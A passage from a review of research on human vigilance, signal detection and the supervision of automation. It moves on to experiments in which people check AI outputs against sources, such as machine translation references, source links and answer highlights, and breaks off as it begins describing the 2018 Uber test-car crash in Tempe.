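The share of double jumps that observers caught fell sharply between the first and second half-hours, then more slowly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the first fall at about 10 per cent. Psychologists call this loss the *vigilance decrement*, and many later experiments have reproduced it. At least half of the loss typically occurs within 15 minutes, and it is complete after 20 to 35 minutes. *Predicting Human Performance III*, a review of experiments with simple visual signals, describes the loss as small and attributes larger losses with dynamic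 stimuli to tired eyes.

The task can matter more than the time on watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) presents results from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, they fell from roughly 70 per cent to just above 50, so people there missed more signals at the start than people in the first laboratory did at the end.

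Performance also declines less consistently over a watch in realistic work. Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft into the live display of the North American air defence system. Detection declined only on the midnight to 7 a.m. shift. The FAA, the US aviation authority, had 48 men watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. They became slower at noticing signals when the screen showed 16 targets, but not when it showed 4 or 8.

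### A standard in view or in memory

The blank face in the clock test doesn't show how long a normal jump is, so people have to remember it. Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies called this a *successive* task. In a *simultaneous* task, everything needed for the judgment is in view, as when a person judges whether one of two lights is brighter. When Parasuraman and Davies classified earlier experiments in 1977, they found that sensitivity fell over time only in successive tasks with a fast *event rate*, where a new item to judge came at least every 2.5 seconds or so.

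In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, people listened for target sounds over three 15-minute blocks, hearing either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and the target was a tone within it. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the target was a slightly louder one. People rated their confidence after every sound, which allowed Parasuraman to separate sensitivity from criterion. Detections and false alarms fell over time in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

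Finding a tone in noise and judging loudness differ in more than the need for memory, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. In the successive version, both lights became slightly dimmer. In one simultaneous version, only one dimmed, so the other served as a visible standard. Detections again fell over time in every version, even with a visible standard, but sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the normal brightness. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that a visible standard protects sensitivity.

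Lanzetta and colleagues found a similar advantage with two bars on a screen. In the first task, people had to notice when one bar was taller than the other, and in the second, when both were taller than usual. Detection in the first task dropped only when the bars appeared 48 times a minute, but in the second it dropped at 24. Based on such results, See suggests giving sentries photographs of real and false intrusions to compare with what they see.

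The distinction between simultaneous and successive tasks resembles the difference between a reviewer who has the specification on the screen and one who has read it and put it away. It doesn't match the distinction between pursuit and compensatory displays, because a compensatory display with a marked zero line also lets the person monitoring it see whether there is an error. With either display, she has to remember how much error is normal, and that part of her task is successive.

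A larger body of data complicates the simple rule. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They measured the fall in sensitivity from the first to the last part of each watch, and most conditions showed one. The mean effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55, with one outlier near 5. (They divided each fall by the variation left over in the time comparison, which normally excludes stable differences between people. The figures therefore look larger than they would on the more familiar scale that includes those differences.)

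They also separated *sensory* tasks, such as judging brightness, from *cognitive* tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. The table shows how the predicted effect size changed as the event rate rose from 5 to 60 a minute:

| | Sensory task | Cognitive task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard in view (simultaneous) | Fell modestly | Rose from near 0 to about 0.5 |
| Standard remembered (successive) | Rose from near 0 to about 1.0 | Fell modestly |

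Parasuraman's rule holds for sensory tasks. With symbols, the pattern reverses, and a fast pace reduces sensitivity when the standard is in view. Checking text or numbers against a displayed reference is more like the tasks in the upper right cell, so displaying the reference may not prevent a loss of sensitivity. But the symbols in these experiments were much simpler than a specification. In one task, for example, people had to spot a zero among blurred digits. The cells also contain different experiments, which may differ in more than the three features that See and colleagues analysed.

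### Three ways to miss more faults

As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out, a lower detection rate can result from a change in either sensitivity or criterion. There is also a third possibility, which is that the monitor sometimes isn't attending at all. The table compares the three, using invented numbers for a person who at first catches 80 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of normal events:

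| What has changed | Faults caught | False alarms per 200 normal events | Measured $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Stricter criterion | 64% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lower sensitivity | 64% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Attends only 80% of the time | 64% | 8 | 2.1 |

The person in the last row judges as well as ever when she is watching, but her measured sensitivity falls almost as much as it does for the person in the row above. An experimenter could distinguish the two people only by telling 8 false alarms from 10, which takes far more data than one watch provides.

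Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. John Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explains part of the decrement and frequently all of it. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent. The 1995 analysis made a loss of sensitivity seem much more common.

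Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. In many experiments, people raise hardly any false alarms, even at the start. If they become stricter, their detections fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the usual formulas register the stricter criterion as lower sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals. That comparison still showed people adopting a stricter criterion.

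Luna and colleagues later found something similar in a large data set, where sensitivity declined only among people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero. But Fraulini and colleagues criticised the methods and theory behind the 2016 argument, and *The vigilance decrement* says that the argument ignores large parts of the literature. Parasuraman's first experiment, for example, used confidence ratings, which are less vulnerable to the problem of near-zero false-alarm rates.

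A better method is to vary the strength of the signals. A person with a stricter criterion misses mainly weak signals, while one whose attention has lapsed also misses strong ones. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found evidence for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. A year later, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to Luna's data, which had earlier shown evidence for lower sensitivity, and found evidence for lapses instead.

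The newest results still conflict on whether sensitivity falls over time. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to any that stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Over time their sensitivity fell and their criterion became stricter. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in performance on another continuous task to the change in criterion alone. A stricter criterion is therefore the best-established change. Sensitivity probably does fall somewhat in demanding tasks, but by less than the 1995 figures suggest.

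### Why performance falls

The oldest common explanation, *underload*, is that watching demands so little that people become drowsy. Grier et al. (2003) contrast this view with studies in which people rated the mental workload of vigilance tasks as high. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, these ratings are generally higher than those for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In one experiment, people's self-rated fatigue rose by 120 per cent during a 40-minute watch.

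These ratings support *resource theory*, which holds that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. See considers it the most broadly supported theory. The theory also predicts that performance should decline more on successive tasks, because remembering a standard takes up resources. But high workload ratings don't show that these resources have run out, since a bored person who has to force herself to keep looking would also call the task demanding.

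A third explanation is that the mind wanders to something more interesting. Donald and Donald had 42 surveillance camera operators watch 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 per cent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. The operators alternated between engagement and disengagement, which fits the idea of lapses in attention better than the idea of a steady drain.

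None of these accounts explains very well why the criterion becomes stricter. Craig offered a simpler reason in 1978, after analysing 30 published studies. He suggested that people begin by expecting too many targets, and so report more than there are. As the watch goes on, they learn how rare targets are and report fewer. If he is right, part of the decrement is learning, and it should shrink when people know the true rate from the start. Learning can't be the whole explanation, because a rest or a telephone call can restore performance without giving people any information about how common targets are.

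### When the automation usually works

Only the person watching Mackworth's clock can catch a double jump. Someone supervising automation, by contrast, knows that the machine handles most problems by itself, which gives her another reason to look away. Researchers use the term *complacency* for monitoring a system too little because it has been reliable.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice automation failures. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when the automation missed one. The automation's reliability was constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group caught far fewer of the automation's failures than the other group. In a second experiment, where watching the engines was the only task,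 people detected failures well and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

When automation is constantly reliable, people probably get used to giving it little attention, while a period of poor reliability reminds them to check it. The second experiment suggests that people miss failures because of how they divide their attention, rather than because they can't see them. It also limits the finding, because people who only supervise have less reason to look elsewhere.

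In the later comparison by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught far more engine malfunctions by hand than with automation. Some of the difference may come from the rarity of the malfunctions left for people, since the automation handled most of them, rather than from the change of role. Experience did not remove the problem, since Gawron reports a detection rate below 60 per cent for pilots. In another experiment in the same series, people caught a smaller share of failures the more reliable the automation was.

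A lower detection rate by the supervisor doesn't necessarily make the whole system less safe, because better automation can leave fewer malfunctions to catch. In an invented example with 1,000 malfunctions, the automation handles 900 and a person catches 70 per cent of the remaining 100, so 30 go unnoticed. If better automation handles 990 and the person catches only 40 per cent of the remaining 10, 6 go unnoticed.

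Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a related objection in 2000, arguing that a monitor who misses a failure may still have been looking as often as she should. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that people look less often, which detection rates alone can't establish.

### Rare faults

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look at each image for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this *prevalence effect* in 2005 by having people search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer, so some misses came from hasty key presses.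 In later experiments with harder searches, people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers.

Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar pattern in a vigilance task in 1969. People looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six, and the share of rows that contained one varied from 2 to 36 per cent. Detections and false alarms both rose with that share, which is consistent with people becoming more willing to report a target.

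When faults are rare, an alarm is also less likely to be correct. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty, and flags 80 per cent of the faulty outputs and 5 per cent of the sound ones. She raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. If 100 of the outputs were faulty and she flagged them at the same rates, 80 of her 125 alarms would be correct.

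Signal detection theory specifies how much evidence she should want when faults are this rare. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best rule is to flag an output when its appearance is at least $\beta$ times as likely for a faulty output as for a sound one, where

$$\beta = \frac{\text{number of sound outputs}}{\text{number of faulty outputs}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

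Suppose that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The table shows what this reviewer would do if she followed the rule perfectly, with the same sensitivity ($d' = 2.5$) in every row:

| Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Share of faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 103 | 47% |
| 10 | 63% | 15 | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 22% |

When one output in 1,000 is faulty, the ideal reviewer misses the fault nearly three times out of four. So a low detection rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. It may mean that her errors have different consequences for her than for everyone else, for instance if her manager complains about every false alarm and nobody traces missed faults back to her. Telling her to be careful doesn't change those consequences. Better sensitivity would help no matter how rare faults are.

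### Remedies

Mackworth tried several remedies. According to Noyes, people did better with shorter spells of work, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines. Half an hour's rest or a telephone interruption could reduce or remove the decrement, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Much shorter breaks also helped in 1958, when Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every 5 minutes while they watched a clock-like device and responded to flashes of light. Their detections declined and their responses slowed markedly less than those of a group without interruptions.

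*Feedback* means telling people what they caught and missed. In a 40-minute simulation of air traffic control, it raised detections throughout and slowed their decline. According to See, false feedback also improves performance, and so does letting people judge their own performance, even though they judge it inaccurately. Feedback therefore seems to work mainly by motivating people rather than by teaching them what a fault looks like. In real supervision, nobody can give prompt feedback on a fault that everyone has missed, unless someone put it there on purpose.

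*Planted faults* make that possible, and they also make faults less rare. Mackie and colleagues inserted artificial signals into a simulated four-hour sonar watch. People detected signals faster, even with only one signal an hour. In a longer experiment with four signals an hour on four consecutive nights, detection declined in the control group but not in the group with inserted signals. Donald tried the method on 73 people who watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant. The results suggested better attention but were not statistically significant, perhaps because convincing artificial behaviour is hard to insert into a video.

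Planting faulty outputs is worthwhile if the reviewer's criterion was too strict or if it keeps her attention from drifting. Suppose someone adds 100 faulty outputs to the 1,000 that contain 10 real faults, which raises the fault rate to 10 per cent. If she adjusts her criterion fully to the new rate, she will catch about 9 of the 10 real faults instead of 6, but raise about 114 false alarms instead of 15. Under the assumptions above, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra catches, because her criterion was already right.

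A second observer is a more expensive remedy. In a 40-minute watch for aircraft on a collision path, pairs whose members worked independently caught on average 25 per cent more targets than single observers. If two people like the reviewer with 80 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms made independent errors, the 1,000 outputs would give these results:

| Rule | Real faults caught (of 10) | False alarms |
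|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 9.6 | 97 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Drury and colleagues found that two industrial inspectors told good items from bad ones best when an item was rejected only if both rejected it. In the example, that rule still lets more faults through than a single reviewer does, so it suits cases where false alarms are a serious problem. People's errors are also not fully independent, particularly if they work together. Wiener found in 1964 that teams of two or three who shared a display did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, and that three people working separately did better than a team of three.

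The remedy designed specifically for automation is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same combination of tracking, fuel management and automated engine monitoring, over three 30-minute sessions. Everyone caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some people then took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than people whose engine task stayed automated throughout. This fits Kessel and Wickens's finding that people monitor a system better after steering it. However, no group spent the 10 minutes on a different task, so the change of activity may have helped as much as practice with the engines.

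## Experiments in which people check AI outputs against a source or reference

A person checking a summary or a program often has neither a target that is always correct nor an error that an instrument can record, while a person in a tracking experiment has both. The table compares the two tasks.

| | Tracking | Checking AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A moving target, correct by definition | A source text or specification, which may be incomplete or wrong |
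| Output | A continuous movement | A finished text or program, or an agent's long series of steps |
| Error | A distance | A difference that someone has to find and judge |
| Delay | A fraction of a second | Seconds or minutes of reading |
| Attention | The target is always on the screen | The reviewer often decides whether to open the reference |

### Where the comparison breaks

The error is the weakest match between tracking tasks and text review. Two experimenters who record the same tracking run get the same error, but two reviewers of the same text often disagree about how good it is. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) asked people to rate 100 machine translations from 1 to 5. Pairs of raters who compared a translation with the same reference had an average *kappa* of 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement.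 Kappa rose to 0.66 when Fomicheva and Specia ignored differences of a single point. Some experimenters avoid such disagreements by using questions with a single right answer, but they then learn little about faults that are a matter of judgment.

The reference can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human translations that WMT, an annual machine translation conference, uses as references. WMT's annotators had marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the reference segments, depending on the language pair, though some of these errors were only stylistic. The human reference ranked first among all translations in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. A reviewer who trusts a faulty reference will reject correct outputs and accept outputs that contain the same mistake.

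Reviewers can read a finished text at their own pace, but supervising AI agents brings back some of the time pressure of tracking. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers of an agent have to judge a whole trajectory of tool use, memory and delegation rather than one output. They expect these properties to leave the operator less time to intervene, but they leave the assessment of supervision to later work.

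### Three conditions for catching a fault

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For the shipping program, the reviewer must have the specification, notice that the program has 60 euros where the specification has 50, and realise that this is a fault and not an agreed exception.

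If she can't catch a fault in any other way, the three chances multiply. Suppose that she opens the specification for half of the programs, notices 80 per cent of the differences when she does, and judges 90 per cent of those correctly. She will catch 36 per cent of the faults. A better display that made every difference obvious would raise this to 45 per cent, whereas opening the specification every time would raise it to 72 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

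Experiments often measure only the final result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they focus on scepticism, verification or reliance. Studies of reliance, such as one in which people solved mazes with simulated AI advice, record whether people accept a wrong answer but not whether they use a reference to judge it.

If a study counts rejections of correct answers as well as wrong ones, a sensitivity $d'$ can be calculated by treating each rejection as a fault report. The $d'$ values below are calculated this way from the published percentages, and are approximate because they pool many people.

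### Sources that people can open

The most informative experiment on availability is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers registered their analysis in advance and recruited 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta, an AI system the researchers had invented, also answered each question. Half of its answers were wrong, but participants didn't know that. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither.

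| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. This is a result of the material, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look right. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves. (Each $d'$ has a standard error of roughly 0.1.)

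With an explanation, people rejected fewer answers, both correct and wrong, which is mainly a change of criterion (how readily they reject any answer). With sources alone, they rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the correct ones. Their sensitivity therefore improved, but it stayed close to zero, and they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, their average confidence was 5.4 out of 7 with sources and 4.9 without.

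The benefit was small partly because people usually did not open the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people opened at least one source in only 26 per cent of the tasks that offered any.

| Use of sources | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None offered | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.26 |
| Offered but not opened | 24.2% | 25.2% | −0.03 |
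| At least one opened | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.57 |

Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference between the last two rows may come from more careful people clicking more often. People who opened a source still accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, even though the researchers had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate. Perhaps people didn't find the right passage, or misread it. Either way, opening the reference satisfied only the first of the three preconditions.

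Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 17 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. They therefore accepted about 70 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, even though the evidence against each one was in the same paragraph. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

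People may check more when somebody is watching. Before the main experiment, the same researchers observed 16 people over video calls as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. They checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64 per cent) where ChatGPT provided any. They had often asked for the sources themselves, so this figure isn't fully comparable with the 26 per cent.

*CANDY* (2025) reports a smaller study in which 48 people at four levels of education judged whether claims in Chinese were misinformation. Access to web search in addition to an AI system raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average for claims from before 2023 and 4 points for claims from after 2023. The AI system alone scored 78 per cent on the older claims and 71 per cent on the newer ones, so search seems to have helped more where the AI was weaker. Each level of education had only 12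 people, and the accuracy figures do not separate missed misinformation from false alarms.

### Highlights that link an answer to its source

A display can also help with the second precondition, detection, by showing which parts of the output correspond to which parts of the reference. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 63 students. Each student had up to 2 minutes to check each of ten AI answers to arithmetic problems or to questions about a passage. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. The other group saw the same text without highlights.

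| Display | Average time | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 s | 54.8% | 15.5% | 1.1 |
| Plain text | 62 s | 72.2% | 21.2% | 1.4 |

Students with highlights worked faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They needed stronger evidence before reporting a fault, and they were probably also somewhat worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The evidence that they accepted more wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they accepted more correct ones. The difference between the groups is about 2.6 standard errors for wrong answers and only 0.9 for correct answers, assuming that the standard deviations Nguyen and colleagues report describe differences between students and that the groups were about equal in size.

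Highlights may mislead because an AI system can link the right passages and still reason incorrectly. For example, it could highlight "50 euros" in both the specification and its explanation of the program, but apply the rule to the wrong orders. The same system writes the answer and chooses the highlights, so a fact it overlooked is likely to stay unmarked in both places. But highlights can also help. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights reduced decision time and poor ones reduced accuracy.

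Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, since most AI answers are correct. Their results do imply this when fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that people perform as they did in the experiment:

| | Wrong answers caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
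|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 55 | 140 | 81.5% |
| Plain text | 72 | 191 | 78.2% |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

A reviewer who never looks at anything does best on this measure. Reviewers using plain text catch 17 more faults and raise 51 more false alarms, so plain text is the better display if missing one fault is worse than raising about three false alarms. They also take about 4 hours longer to review the 1,000 answers, or roughly 15 minutes for each extra fault caught.

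People can do far better when the comparison is easy. To check their test material, Kim and colleagues showed native speakers an English source text with two translations, one clean and one corrupted. Some of the corrupted versions contained a wrong name or reversed a negation, while others were full of typing errors. The speakers preferred the clean version in 99.8 per cent of cases and called the rest ties. Reviewers usually have a harder task, because they see only one version and don't know whether it contains a fault.

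None of these experiments gave one group only a list of differences and another group the reference and the output separately, which would be the counterpart of comparing a compensatory display with a pursuit display. The highlighting experiment comes closest because it varied how much the display helped readers with the comparison, but both groups could see the full question. Its result suggests that people may respond to this help by doing less of the comparison themselves.

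In code review, test results are similar to an error-only display, because a passing test shows the reviewer only that the program met one requirement. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of how reviewers verify pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. For complicated logic written by a person, 52.6 per cent said they would trust the author's reasoning. Only 15.0 per cent said they would trust an AI system's output if the tests passed. The two options aren't equivalent, so their wording may account for part of the gap. Respondents reported using different kinds of checks on AI-written code, but not more kinds. Some would split the change into smaller parts, and others would reject it until a person explained it. These are self-reports, and people who intend to check don't always do so.

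### Does a displayed reference bias the reviewer?

Even a reviewer who reads the reference may misinterpret how the output differs from it. A sentence can have many good translations, so an output can differ from a reference translation without being wrong. Machine translation researchers have disagreed since 2016 about whether people take this into account.

Fomicheva and Specia used 100 Chinese news sentences, each with a machine translation into English and four references by professional translators. Twenty English speakers in four groups judged how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, and each group saw a different reference. A fifth group of five people who could read Chinese compared the translations with the original. The table gives each reference group's average rating, together with the BLEU score, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases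 the machine translations share with that reference:

| Reference | Average rating (1 to 5) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Raters also agreed less with each other when they had different references (average kappa 0.16) than when they had the same one (0.20). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters towards outputs with similar wording, and recommended that raters compare translations with the original text instead.

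In one of their examples, the machine wrote "But all this is beyond the control of you". Raters gave this an average of 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself". The example only partly supports their case, because the second reference has a different meaning. Raters had to judge how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, so the lower rating may have been correct.

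Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed these data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and disagreed. Fomicheva and Specia had estimated the uncertainty of the kappa values by recalculating them many times from random samples of rater pairs. Ma and colleagues found that several mistakes in this procedure, including taking too few samples and making them too small, had made the confidence intervals too narrow. After they corrected the mistakes, the intervals for the same reference and for different references overlapped.

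They also argued that the differences between the average ratings prove nothing, because the four group averages span 0.76 points while the averages of individual raters with the same reference span up to 0.97. This argument is weaker, because it compares averages over five people with averages for single people, which vary more. Judging from the ranges that Ma and colleagues report, chance alone would typically spread four such group averages over about 0.3 points. The observed spread is more than twice that, and a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.02. So the choice of reference probably affected how high the ratings were. But similar wording doesn't seem to explain the effect, since the group whose reference overlapped least with the machine translations gave the highest ratings.

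Ma and colleagues then ran a new experiment with the same 100 translations and 70 others from English into Spanish. Online workers rated each translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against a *post-edit*, which is the machine's output after a professional translator has corrected it. The post-edit therefore differs from the output only where the output was wrong. If people favoured translations worded like the reference, a good translation with unusual wording would score well against the post-edit and badly against the ordinary reference.

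This hardly ever happened. Ratings against the post-edit and ratings against the ordinary reference had a correlation of 0.89 for Chinese and 0.85 for Spanish. BLEU, which does reward similar wording, correlated with the ratings against the post-edit at only 0.40 and 0.59. One translation in each set scored much worse against the ordinary reference. The Chinese reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the machine and the human translator had interpreted "a straightforward man" differently, and both readings were acceptable.

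Both sides may be partly right. Ma and colleagues standardised the ratings before comparing them, and a correlation doesn't change if one reference makes everyone stricter by the same amount. Their experiment shows that the reference hardly changes which translations people consider better, while the 2016 averages suggest that it may change how highly people rate them all. In signal detection terms, the reference may shift the criterion without reducing sensitivity. Such a shift matters little to someone ranking AI systems but could matter a good deal to a reviewer who accepts or rejects single outputs. Ma and colleagues also averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation, which removes most of the individual errors a single reviewer would make.

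WMT used both methods in the following years. In 2019, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), raters compared translations from German into English with a reference, but judged translations from English into German and Russian without one. For German into English, they judged a human translation alongside the machine translations, using another human translation as the reference. Any bias towards the reference could therefore have made the human translation being judged look worse.

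Whether references bias human raters remains disputed. Kim and colleagues treat the bias as established and cite Ma and colleagues' 2017 paper as extending the 2016 finding, although that paper reported no significant evidence of bias. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) cites both papers, and its title is a statement against leaving out the source. The concern has also shifted towards mistakes in the references, which Ma and colleagues expected to be rare but the WMT annotations show are common.

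These mistakes can distort an automatic score. When Kim and colleagues put wrong names into the references, even the two most robust metrics they tested scored the translation higher than with the correct reference in about a quarter of cases. The score alone would not show a reviewer that the reference was at fault, but she could find out by reading the original text. Ma and colleagues assumed that online workers would ignore the original whenever a reference was also on the screen. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues found that AI evaluators relied heavily on the reference and made little use of the source.

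### What checking costs

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people took an average of 2.1 minutes per question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. They answered 60 per cent of questions correctly when they opened a source and 49 per cent when they didn't. Even if the sources caused all of the improvement, people would have had to spend more than 9 extra minutes for each additional correct answer. All participants received the same payment, so those who never opened a source lost no money. They may have skipped the sources because checking wasn't worth their time, rather than because they trusted the AI.

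The same calculation applies to a reviewer at work. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault times the time lost by missing it exceeds the time the check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests how a reviewer responds to this trade-off, using an AI model instead of a person. The model checked short financial briefs, written by another AI system, against companies' quarterly reports. Its instructions set the time for each lookup in a report at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 10 hours. Nine lookups covered the whole brief, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than $27/600 = 4.5$ per cent of the briefs contained an error.

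With a limited number of lookups, the model caught these shares of the faulty briefs. The last column is calculated from the shares and the prices:

| Lookups | Cost | Faulty briefs caught | Better than no check if the share of faulty briefs exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 min | 32% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 9 min | 48% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 27 min | 100% | 4.5% |

The first lookup was the most valuable, because the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as random choice would. Each further lookup added about 8 percentage points. At these prices, a single lookup is best when between 1.6 and 5.9 per cent of the briefs are faulty, and a full check is best above that. The model used partial checks less than it should have, although it lost little by doing so. The figures come from only 25 faulty briefs for each number of lookups. They don't directly measure how people perform, and people may be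 better or worse than the model at guessing which line to check.

As in the earlier calculation of how often a supervisor should look, a more reliable system justifies less checking. If only 1 per cent of the briefs were faulty, even a single lookup wouldn't be worthwhile under these assumptions. If a link to the exact line of the report cut a lookup from 3 minutes to 1, a full check would be worthwhile when more than 1.5 per cent of the briefs were faulty, instead of 4.5 per cent. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a related point about scientific papers. An author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, so a small saving per check adds up over many readers.

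But in the highlighting experiment, the students saved a quarter of their time and missed more faults, which suggests that making checks faster can also make them less accurate. A link that takes the reviewer to the right line of the source still requires her to read it, whereas a highlight can give the impression that the comparison has already been made. No experiment described here varied the effort people needed to check an output while keeping the information the same, which would be the best way to measure how effort affects reliance. Employers can also discourage checking. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

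### Changes over a review session

The students in the highlighting experiment checked only ten answers each, and Theta's users only eight, too few to show whether reviewers get worse over time. Fomicheva and Specia had raters work for about an hour and divided the 100 translations into successive blocks of 20 to look for fatigue.

Raters agreed with each other most in the second block. The gap between raters with the same reference and raters with different references was smallest in the third block. Towards the end, each person's ratings varied less from one translation to the next. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that people need some practice to recognise acceptable differences, and that tired raters give similar scores to everything.

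The data fit this explanation but don't test it well. Calculating agreement within a block requires raters to have judged the same translations in it, so everyone apparently saw them in the same order. In that case, the last 20 translations may have been more alike in quality. Less varied ratings also don't necessarily mean that raters missed more faults. An experimenter could separate the effect of time from that of the material by giving each rater a different order and planting the same known faults early for some raters and late for others.

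## Records of people supervising automation in use

Field records show supervisors who have grown used to a system and think nobody is watching, whereas people in a laboratory know they are being tested and seldom work with the same system for months. But field records are much worse than laboratory studies at explaining why a supervisor missed a fault. Investigators usually open a file only after supervision has failed, and faults that people catch in time mostly leave no record, so nearly every case on file is a miss, however good supervisors are in general.

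### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat, whom the company called an operator, was a monitor in the sense used here, because her job was to watch the road and the automation and to take over in an emergency.

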